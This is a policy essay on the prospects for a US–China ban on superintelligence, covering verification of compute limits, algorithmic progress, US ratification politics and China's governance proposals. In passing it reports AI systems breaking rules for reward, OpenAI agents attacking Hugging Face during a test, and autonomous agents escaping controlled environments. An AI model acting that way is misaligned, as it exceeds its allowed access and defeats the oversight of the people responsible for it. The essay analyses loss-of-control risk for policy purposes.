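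The points about intelligence are fair criticism of loose talk, and they make a legal definition of superintelligence harder to write, but they do less to show that the risk is small. A group of systems could become dangerous through hacking, planning and persuasion even if nobody could score its intelligence. Self-improvement doesn't have to continue forever to be dangerous either, because levelling off far above human ability would be enough. On goals, Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test, as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. Breaking rules for reward is a long way from wanting to exterminate anyone, but it counts against the idea that such systems will reliably stay within their instructions. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define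 something that, by hypothesis, we can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and give the example of viruses, which were hard to conceive of before modern medicine.

The argument about lost benefits is stronger, and the game can account for it. Suppose a ban leaves both states exposed to a 5% chance of some other, equally bad catastrophe that superintelligence would have prevented. Stopping together is then worth −50 instead of 0, and the level of risk at which a joint stop can hold rises from about 9% to about 14%. A ban can therefore still be rational, but only at a higher level of risk. Much also depends on how many of the benefits require superintelligence. Specialised systems might be able to design vaccines, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would allow those systems, although its limits on training would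 rule out some more capable general systems that could have helped.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see the risk as higher. They cite the open letters of 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries signed that November, and the safety institutes that followed. These show that loss of control became a respectable subject for officials. But a government can fund a safety institute because it thinks there is a 1% chance of disaster, or because it wants to race more carefully. Trump also revoked Biden's order on returning to office in January 2025. Rendall and colleagues are less hopeful. They think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction unless there is concrete evidence. They see one advantage in this, since a government that doesn't believe in superintelligence has no reason to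 start a war over it.

Convincing one government of the danger is not enough. Suppose the United States puts the risk at 20% and China at 5%, or the other way round, with every other payoff as at the start. The more worried state would stop if it were 35% confident that its rival would stop too. But it can work out that a rival who puts the risk at 5% gains by racing whatever anyone else does. It therefore races too, despite expecting a one in five chance of catastrophe. Without outside penalties, the less worried state decides the outcome. Abraham and colleagues accordingly expect incentives to favour acceleration until the powers have ways to coordinate that rest on "common knowledge of the global risks", which requires each government to see the danger and know that the other sees it.

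## Could each side check that the other was complying?

Even if the United States and China came to agree about the danger, neither would be likely to stop developing superintelligence just because the other promised to stop. The Soviet Union kept a secret biological weapons programme after joining a treaty that had no inspections. Before signing, a government would want to know how it could verify that the others were complying.

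The game in the previous section shows roughly how reliable the checks would have to be. At a risk of 5%, a side that cheats gains 45 if its rival doesn't notice in time and loses 31 if the rival does and races too. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the rival has about a 59% chance of noticing in time. At a risk of 3%, the checks have to work about 86% of the time, and at 2%, almost always. So governments that see little danger would need the most reliable inspections, but would also have the least reason to accept them.

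### What outsiders can see

A large data centre is hard to hide. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers usually found on much bigger buildings. In one test the paper cites, software recognised every data centre above that size in satellite images but missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Small sites are also hard to spot in electricity records, because millions of businesses use as much power as that container.

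Whether this is good enough depends on the limit. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four set a ceiling on training: 10²⁴ operations in the MIRI draft, 10²⁵ in another, and 10²⁷ in the other two. If a hidden site's chips ran at half their top speed, it would reach these ceilings in roughly the following times:

| Size of hidden site | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
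|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 8 months | 6 years | 630 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 23 days | 8 months | 63 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 2 days | 23 days | 6 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 6 hours | 2 days | 8 months |

The MIRI limit is stricter than the loosest limit and, in theory, safer, but it is far harder to check. A site with 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, could break the MIRI limit in about three weeks but would need a lifetime to break the loosest one.

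Deliberate concealment makes compliance even harder to check. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures they use, counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of them to an owner but has matched only 15% to a particular facility. Koopmanschap and Barten expect around a million to remain unaccounted for after more investigation. Epoch relied on public sources and looked only for big sites, so intelligence agencies can presumably do better.

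New chips are much easier to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the specialised memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Inspectors could log each chip from the factory to its data centre and, if that failed, halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten think secret factories for frontier chips are infeasible for the next few years, which makes chip supply the most reliable point of control available. However, controlling supply does nothing about chips already sold. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, also wants governments to keep chipmaking equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept future verification. That would keep chip production concentrated, but it could also give countries denied the equipment more reason to build their own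 factories.

### What is hard to see

Research leaves much less trace than a data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But researchers need larger experiments to learn which ideas still work at scale, and those are easier to notice.

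Researchers may be easier to track than their experiments. Scher estimates that perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, few enough that their disappearance into a secret project might attract attention. Someone involved might also reveal the project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4 and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini. Tracking researchers would become less useful if AI systems took over most of the research, because a government could copy those systems without recruiting anyone.

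A cheat could also split one training run among many small sites. Barnett notes that leading companies and smaller groups keep publishing better ways to do this. Inspectors could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, or internet providers could look for suspicious traffic, but a competent adversary might disguise it.

Monitoring existing chips is difficult because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy of a model is gone, so a government that trained a dangerous model before joining a ban could delete it and still be unable to convince its rival. A ban would therefore be easier to verify before anyone had built such a model than afterwards.

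### Why governments refuse inspectors

Inspectors could settle many of these doubts, but states have often kept them out, and not only to hide violations. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but they may also reveal where a base is vulnerable or what other weapons it holds. The inspecting side might then do better by attacking or rearming than by keeping the deal.

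In their model, a more open state is easier to check for cheating but also easier to defeat. A deal is possible only if the inspected state can safely be open enough to deter cheating. If inspections revealed nothing beyond whether the state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the state could keep opening up until cheating became hopeless.

Their starkest case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections. Inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes, but that office also ran his personal security, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

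Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in dockyards that spies could watch. They failed to limit aircraft, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers and nobody could detect the switch without going inside. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

A rival can find a very large data centre from space, much as it could once count battleships. Checking what the chips inside are doing is more like the problem with aircraft, because the same building might train a commercial chatbot and analyse intelligence for the defence ministry. To prove that no banned training was under way, the operator might have to reveal which models the armed forces use and how much computing they have. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma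 states face when they want to curb a military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology.

The obvious compromise, inspecting commercial data centres but exempting military ones, would leave states a natural place to cheat. Under the MIRI limit, even 1,000 exempt chips would be enough to cheat. Alternatively, a state could switch its chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, which Barnett suggests as a last resort. This would reveal few secrets, but the chips could no longer be used commercially. Coe and Vaynman mention an interwar equivalent, a ban on making any motor vehicles, including civilian ones.

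Their account of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is more encouraging. American negotiators first demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The two sides settled for narrower access, with a sensor at a missile factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence, so the secrets mattered less than the leaders had thought.

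A neutral inspectorate could help in the same way if both powers trusted it, but the infiltration in Iraq gives them reason not to. Domestic politics can matter too. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that a new leader or social unrest can lead governments that expected deception to take a calculated risk on a deal with intensive verification. A government's refusal today is therefore weak evidence of what its next leader would accept.

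### What each proposal asks a state to reveal

Baker and colleagues, most of them at RAND, propose that a state first declare its large groups of AI chips and what they had been used for. Others would then check that the declaration was true and complete. The chips' locations are less sensitive than their uses, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Reports on use would cover model weights, training data and code, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. The researchers therefore propose that secured computers examine this material and release little more than a pass or fail result, much as the missile sensor did.

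They describe six largely independent layers of checks: security features inside chips, devices that sample the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The table lists these alongside measures from the newer work by Scher, Barnett, and Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Measure | What a state would reveal | How ready it is |
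|---|---|---|
| Satellites and other intelligence | Nothing voluntarily, though a treaty could forbid interference | In use; satellites work best on large sites |
| Chip tracking | The location of every new chip | Feasible at the few existing factories; chips already sold are the gap |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What staff know about compliance | Available at short notice; effectiveness uncertain |
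| Resident inspectors and cameras | The inside of data centres | Familiar from nuclear inspections |
| Data taps and power sensors | Samples of chip traffic; physical measurements | Needs new devices and methods, perhaps millions of units |
| Security features inside chips | A signed record of the code and data each chip used | Early versions exist, but skilled attackers could probably defeat them |
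| Research monitoring | Code, research plans and activity on work devices | Parts have precedents in offices and power plants; some need development |

The technical measures that would best protect secrets are the least ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that all the international proposals it reviews depend on mechanisms that do not yet exist in a form fit for governance. Baker and colleagues report that lone researchers on small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies' chips. It would cost about $120 billion, at the prices they use, to replace four million H100s with more secure chips, and the world now has several times that many AI chips.

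Their scheme also covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times MIRI's limit of 10²⁴. A treaty signed soon would have to rely mainly on intelligence, chip records, staff and visits. These might well expose a crash programme in a giant data centre, but they would give much weaker assurance that nobody was carrying out a run just above the limit.

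### How a compute threshold ages

As algorithms improve, any fixed limit on computing protects less each year. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations now will take 10²⁵ ÷ *g*ᵗ after *t* years. On 16 H100s, the most that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored, 10²⁵ operations would take about 40 years. After three years of progress, the picture is very different:

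| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed after three years | Time on 16 H100s | Years until the need falls below 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²³ | 18 months | 6.3 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10²² | 67 days | 3.9 |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | Under 2 hours | 1.7 |

The last column matters because developers have no duties below 10²² operations under the MIRI draft.

The rates of 3 and 60 are the ends of the range that Barnett reports from existing estimates, and the evidence doesn't clearly favour one figure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examines an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year, and finds that the gains depend heavily on scale. For tiny models trained with 10¹⁶ operations, the ten-year gain may have been only 20-fold. The paper also attributes 72% of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch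 to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. A steady yearly rate may therefore be a poor guide to how long a ban would last, since the threshold could hold for years and then fail suddenly after another such change in design. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checks its own estimate by finding newer models that matched older ones with less computing, but has too little data to show how the rate varies with scale.

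*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that computing at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period it studied, while efficiency gains shared across developers came to only 7.5-fold. A cap on computing would therefore remove the main source of recent progress. But developers differed by up to 61-fold in the computing they needed for a given capability, so a single treaty limit could hold back an inefficient developer while leaving an efficient one plenty of room to advance.

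A ban that restricted research would also slow efficiency gains. Scher guesses that making frontier research a crime would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. If effort fell to 10% and the yearly gain fell in proportion on a logarithmic scale, three years of progress would reduce the computing needed by 28%, instead of the 96% expected from threefold yearly gains. The threshold would last many times longer, but only if inspectors could police research, the activity that is hardest to see. A secret state programme, or AI systems that did the research, could restore much of the old pace.

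Without such restrictions, the authorities would have to keep lowering the limit. Governments that had agreed to inspections of giant data centres would be asked to open university clusters and then small offices. Each reduction in the limit would need fresh consent from governments or a treaty body with the power to impose it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls the 1991 nuclear arms treaty START perhaps the closest precedent for such an agreement. START had a term of 15 years, over which threefold yearly gains would reduce the computing needed by a factor of about 14 million. It also allowed withdrawal at six months' notice, which is as long as the American lead that Scher and colleagues estimated.

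*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which growing computing power lets a secret project catch up with the frozen frontier more quickly the longer the pause lasts, leaving the other side less time to respond. In one worked example, monitoring good enough to deter a breakout remains worth its cost for 18.9 months. Matched safety research that each side can verify extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. The decimals come from the model's assumptions and deserve little trust, but cheaper monitoring would plausibly let a pause last longer.

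Baker and colleagues doubt that states could indefinitely keep AI below a fixed level of computing power or capability. They see verification as a way to gain time to develop defences against dangerous systems, and suggest limiting chip production and large experiments if more time is needed. The permanent prohibition in the Sanders–Casar bill would need such limits, or stronger measures, for as long as it was in force.

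## What would bring the United States to agree?

Even if inspectors could give Washington all the confidence it wanted, a president would still have to seek an agreement, and enough members of Congress would have to vote for it. In 1988, the political scientist Robert Putnam described negotiations of this kind as two-level games. A leader bargains with a foreign government and also with legislators, party allies and interest groups at home, and a deal has to satisfy both sides. Putnam called the deals that a country's ratifiers would approve its win-set. If two countries' win-sets don't overlap, even skilled diplomats can't negotiate a deal that both countries would ratify.

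The rules for ratification change the size of the win-set, the range of agreements a country would ratify. Suppose inspections range from 0 (none) to 10 (anywhere, at any time), and China would accept anything up to 6. If most American legislators insist on at least 4, the two countries can settle anywhere between 4 and 6. But if the agreement needs two-thirds of the Senate, the deciding vote belongs to a warier senator, who might insist on 7. Then no agreement can pass, even though China and most American legislators would accept the same terms. The United States would also be inspected. A senator who wants level 7 in China might tolerate only level 5 at the Pentagon's data centres, so no deal that set the same level for both countries could satisfy that senator.

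None of this matters until a president puts a deal to Congress, and Donald Trump has given several different reasons for not wanting one.

### What Trump objects to

Trump made his broadest rejection of AI controls on 19 November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, which Xi Jinping chaired. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," he said (The Daily Jagran, 2026). SI is his name for AI in general, so he was rejecting measures far milder than a ban on superintelligence. In the same speech he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "bad elements" that needed careful management.

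Eleven days earlier, Trump had sounded more flexible. When CBS's "60 Minutes" asked whether the country should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China, he replied, "I don't mind guardrails," so long as they didn't leave the United States in "a deep second position" (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). He also said he was ready to work on safeguards with the Democrats, who had just won the midterm elections. In the same interview, he claimed that China has no guardrails (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*). That is wrong as stated, because China has strict rules on content and algorithms, though these wouldn't stop a Chinese company from building superintelligence.

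The objection about second place depends on what China does. If China accepted the same limit and the United States could check it, the limit would not put America behind. Trump's other objections would survive a perfect Chinese promise:

- **Cost.** In an interview with Time that Anews' *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks* (2026) summarises, he warned that regulation could put American technology firms out of business. "We're making a lot of money with that industry," he said. He named the Justice Department as his guardrail, meaning that prosecutors would deal with companies that "do bad things". Prosecutors usually act after the harm, which is little comfort to anyone who expects the harm to be irreversible.
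- **Disbelief.** In September he told an audience in Los Angeles by telephone that "the robots will not be taking over" and that the whole idea was a hoax. In the game described earlier, a leader who puts the risk of losing control below about 2% would rather race than stop, even with a rival he trusts completely.
- **Sovereignty.** By "globalist" he seems to mean rules from an international body with authority over Americans. This would count against a world AI agency, but less clearly against a bargain that he struck himself with Xi. He isn't hostile to arms control as such, since he went to Shenzhen hoping to discuss denuclearisation with Xi and Vladimir Putin.

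China probably isn't the main obstacle. Trump ruled out limits at a summit hosted by Xi, which would have been a good place to offer a matching limit if China were the main obstacle. His refusal could still be a bargaining position. Putnam pointed out that a negotiator who looks unable to concede can get better terms, and Trump has changed his mind on AI before.

### From no rules to voluntary ones

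The Trump administration came into office promising to remove rules on AI. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would restrict the release of its model Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The announcement alarmed officials, and the White House reversed course and backed some safety measures, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials spoke publicly of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves drugs for sale.

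The order that followed was much weaker than that. Trump called off a first signing on 21 May, saying he didn't want anything "to get in the way of that lead" (Binary Breakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). Some people involved wanted mandatory testing. A source told Axios that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, kept the scheme voluntary and got the testing window shortened to 30 days (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026).

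On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to use a classified test to measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers may then give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework, which was still confidential.

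Trump's order leaves Congress free to pass a law requiring licenses for AI models, and Trump could sign it without contradicting the order. Under the order, nothing in the section on AI models shall "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This clause only prevents officials from citing that section as their authority for a licensing scheme, so Tech Policy Press overstates its effect when it describes the clause as explicitly forbidding an FDA for AI.

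Trump went a little further on 29 September with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page commitment that he signed with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of the process. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a line that leaves room for legislation or regulation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

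So the administration has moved toward oversight within a year, and at least the first step followed a scare about what a model could do. But neither document specifies when a developer should stop.

### Republicans who distrust the AI companies

Vice-President JD Vance has come closest to telling the companies to stop. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in September, Vance complained that AI developers announced they had built Frankenstein and then asked for "a one-world governance structure". "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he said (NDTV, *Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation*). He also wanted the developers to give other companies the tools to defend themselves against AI-assisted hacking.

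Vance has told companies not to build something they can't control, which the Guardian treated as a break with Trump's talk of a hoax, according to Digi24's *„Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te”*. It was a small break at most. Vance was putting the responsibility on companies to keep it off the government. Two weeks later he dismissed the idea of AI seizing nuclear weapons but warned of serious cyber risks, as IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026) reports. Still, he could support a law against building AI that companies can't control without having to retract much.

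Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri want the government to do more to regulate AI. Bannon, who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, appeared at a conference on AI in September alongside Bernie Sanders, Fortune reported. He holds no office, but Republican politicians may find it easier to support limits on AI if a prominent Trump ally is already calling for them. Hawley is the sponsor of S. 2938, which he introduced with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, in September 2025. The bill would make developers of the largest AI systems submit them for government evaluation. A company that broke its rules would pay at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

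Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, joined them in March 2026. Because she chaired a subcommittee of the committee handling the bill, Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested there might now be enough influence to get it considered, if industry opposition didn't stop it. But LegisLetter counts only one cosponsor among the committee's 28 members, with 14 Republicans on it yet to sign on. That is very little support for a bill that only requires tests. Interest in the House is a little broader. In September, a bipartisan group of ten members asked their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills after autonomous agents had escaped controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

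### Democrats between a ban and a licence

According to Axios, Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. Greg Casar, his partner in the House, chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and Yassamin Ansari of Arizona was among the members who introduced the bill with him. The Senate version, S. 5493, went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The House version, H.R. 10538, went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, according to The Standard. Neither had become law by December, and unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

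IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* reports that Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech on 2 December and said he would bring the bill back in January. He and Casar had already said the bill should be a top priority if Democrats won both chambers, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Ansari wants her party to take it up on "day 1".

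Many Democrats would regulate AI without banning anything. Blumenthal backs mandatory testing, and in 2023 he and Hawley proposed that an independent body license developers of advanced models. Fortune lists Gavin Newsom of California and Wes Moore of Maryland as possible presidential candidates for 2028. Newsom signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Moore announced a plan to regulate AI. Neither measure is a ban. Even among legislators who are angry with the companies, support for an inquiry is easier to find than support for a ban. Congressman Greg Casar's office names at least 14 colleagues who joined his call for hearings with AI chief executives, from the progressive Rashida Tlaib to Stephen Lynch, a more moderate Massachusetts Democrat. Supporting hearings doesn't commit them to supporting a ban.

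The pause may be the part of the bill most likely to divide the party, because it would take effect at once. According to The Standard, it would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and companies could not even modify or fine-tune these systems while it lasted. A Democrat from a state that depends on the industry could vote more comfortably for a ban on superintelligence than for the pause. The sponsors could separate the two, but a ban without the pause would have little immediate effect and would give companies longer to organise against its enforcement.

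### What a Democratic Congress can and can't do

Democrats won control of Congress in November, as Chow reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026). From January, they will choose committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor. The new chairs can summon executives, demand documents and hold hearings on a ban that Republican chairs could ignore. Casar sits on the House committee that received his bill. Congress can also attach AI provisions to the annual defence bill or to spending bills, which a president is reluctant to veto because the rest of the government depends on them. It might pass funding for verification research this way, or a requirement to report very large training runs.

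A ban is much harder to pass. Under the Senate's filibuster rule, most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. A simple majority could abolish that rule, as majorities did for nominations in 2013 and 2017, but Trump could then veto the bill. Overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted.

Congress cannot negotiate an international agreement itself. Even if it passed the Sanders–Casar bill's instruction to seek such agreements, a president who disliked the policy could open talks and reject every draft. A Congress that wanted a ban more than the president did could strengthen domestic law and wait for the next president. Until then, the United States would be stopping alone, and a unilateral ban is the kind most open to the objection that China would continue development.

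### Three ways to make a promise binding

If a president negotiated an agreement, the United States could adopt it in three ways. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Both chambers of Congress can instead approve an agreement as they would an ordinary law, as they did in 1972 with a five-year freeze on American and Soviet missile launchers. A president can also make an executive agreement alone, under existing presidential powers.

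The table shows how many Republican senators each route would need if every Democrat, including the independents who sit with them, voted in favour. It uses two sizes of Democratic majority as examples. Democrats would need at least 51 seats to control the Senate, because Vance breaks ties. The table also includes a law passed over a veto for comparison, although such a law could create only a domestic ban.

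| Route | Votes required | Republicans needed with 51 Democratic seats | With 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 67 senators, if all 100 are present | 16 | 12 |
| Agreement approved by both chambers | 60 senators to end debate, then majorities in both chambers | 9 | 5 |
| Executive agreement | None | 0 | 0 |
| Domestic law passed over a veto | 67 senators and 290 representatives | 16 | 12 |

An executive agreement is the easiest kind to make, but it is also the easiest to undo. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a vote in Congress. Donald Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined on his first day in office, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal on the first day of his second term. China would have good reason to doubt an AI limit that depended on one president's signature. Such a limit may also conflict with a 1961 law, under which the president needs a treaty or Congress's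 authorisation to limit American armaments in a militarily significant way. Nobody has established whether a limit on AI would count.

An executive agreement also couldn't make it a federal crime to train a model, because only Congress can do that. A president acting alone would have to rely on existing powers, such as export controls and government contracts, and companies would probably challenge any attempt to extend those powers into a ban. A treaty would need legislation too. The Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress didn't pass the law that applied it to private citizens and companies until October 1998. A ban on superintelligence would therefore have to get through both chambers whichever route the president took, which weakens the case for starting with a treaty, since that also needs the support of 67 senators.

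The main argument for a treaty is that it would last longer, but Senate approval doesn't guarantee that. The Senate approved the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles by 93 votes to 5, and Trump withdrew from it in 2019 without asking the Senate again. In 2023, Congress tried to prevent a similar withdrawal from NATO by barring presidents from leaving without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, though no court has ruled on whether that restriction is valid. A similar clause in the law implementing an AI ban might reassure Beijing more than calling the agreement a treaty would.

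### How the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban

Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, in September 1996. He sent it to the Senate a year later. Jesse Helms, the North Carolina Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to take it up until the Senate had dealt with two other agreements he wanted to defeat. Democrats spent two years demanding a vote. In the autumn of 1999, the Republican leader, Trent Lott, offered them one at less than two weeks' notice. He already had enough votes to defeat the treaty.

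Clinton saw that he would lose and asked for a postponement. Sixty-two senators signed a letter supporting a delay, but the two sides couldn't agree on terms. On 13 October, 48 senators voted for the treaty and 51 voted against it, with one voting "present". Only four Republicans supported it. The treaty fell 19 votes short of the required two-thirds and also lacked a simple majority.

Many of the objections to the nuclear test ban would also apply to a ban on superintelligence. Opponents said that a country could secretly set off very small explosions, and press reports shortly before the vote said that the CIA couldn't monitor low-yield Russian tests precisely. Others worried that American warheads might become unreliable without testing. Six former defence secretaries objected in particular to a permanent ban. Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican who had supported many other arms agreements,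 voted no because he doubted that the ban could be verified or that the substitutes for testing would work.

In some ways the test ban was the easier case. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests and China only 45, so a freeze preserved an American advantage. A worldwide network of seismic stations could detect all but small explosions, whereas a hidden training run may produce no signal. The United States had also stopped testing in 1992, so the treaty did not require it to change what it was doing. A ban on superintelligence would stop work on which some of the country's most valuable companies are now spending heavily.

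Polls in 1999 showed large majorities for the treaty, but few senators expected to lose their seats for voting against it. After the defeat, the country still kept to its moratorium on nuclear testing for at least the next quarter of a century, so a government can sometimes maintain a restraint that its legislature won't make binding. The moratorium held because scientists could check old warheads by other means and the generals saw little need for new explosions. AI companies have no such substitute for training a stronger model.

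### A president who could bring Republicans along

In 1999, President Clinton wanted the nuclear test ban treaty and the Senate rejected it. In 2027 the positions may be partly reversed, with Congress more interested in an agreement than the White House. If Trump changed his mind, senators who would attack a Democrat for trusting Beijing might accept a deal from him. Ronald Reagan's reputation as an anti-communist did much to win 93 Senate votes for the 1987 missile treaty.

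A president can also enlarge the win-set by trading other policies for votes, which Putnam called side-payments. In 2010, Obama needed Republican support for the New START nuclear treaty, so he promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain nuclear weapons. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour. For an AI agreement, a president might offer money for cyber defence, which Vance already wants, or guarantees for data centres that run existing AI products rather than train stronger ones. The guarantees might also interest Trump, who is enthusiastic about data centres, but inspectors would have to confirm what each site was doing.

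The terms that would suit the president best differ from what campaigners ask for. He would need a deal he could present as his own bargain with Xi, with no world agency and no promise to limit "SI". It would have to ban only systems that humans couldn't control, and China would have to accept inspections on the same day as the United States. These terms would answer the objections about China and sovereignty, and part of the objection about cost. But he would still not believe in the danger, and a president who thinks it is a hoax has no reason to use his political influence to prevent it.

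If President Trump doesn't change his mind, the next opportunity comes when a new president takes office in January 2029. A Democrat might be more willing to sign a ban, but would probably need a good number of Republican votes in the Senate, which Clinton failed to get for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999.

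## What does China want, and what has it agreed with the United States?

An American president who wanted a ban would need China's cooperation, and Chinese officials sound more worried about losing control of AI than Trump does. In Washington in September 2026, President Xi Jinping called on both countries to "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. But a government that believes its systems will stay controllable can agree with Xi and still build superintelligence. Neither China's main proposals on AI governance nor its agreements with the United States limit how capable AI may become.

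### What Beijing has asked for

Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In it, China supports discussing an international AI governance body under the United Nations and asks for developing countries to have a bigger say (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, 2023).

In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, and China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan. Most of the plan's 13 points concern spreading the technology, through computing infrastructure, data, common standards and help for poorer countries. On safety, it calls for risk assessments, testing and sharing information about threats, but it sets no limit on computing power or capability. Ma (2025), then a deputy foreign minister, told a meeting that week that AI had brought "huge opportunities alongside unpredictable risks and challenges".

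By September 2026 the organisation existed. According to Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026), its purpose is to make AI more accessible and to help countries of the Global South (broadly, the developing world) find their own way to use it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed it as the "natural development" of Xi's initiative, according to a United Nations transcript of his speech. For now it resembles a development agency more than an inspectorate. The International Atomic Energy Agency does both development work and inspections for nuclear technology, so the new body could conceivably take on inspections later, but Washington would have to trust an organisation that China founded.

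Xi's speeches in 2026 focused on growth. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, he called AI a "new engine of world economic growth" that was "moving from the digital world into the physical world". The Chinese Foreign Ministry quoted these words the following month. In Shenzhen in November, he told business leaders that AI innovations had "reached millions of households", according to *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026).

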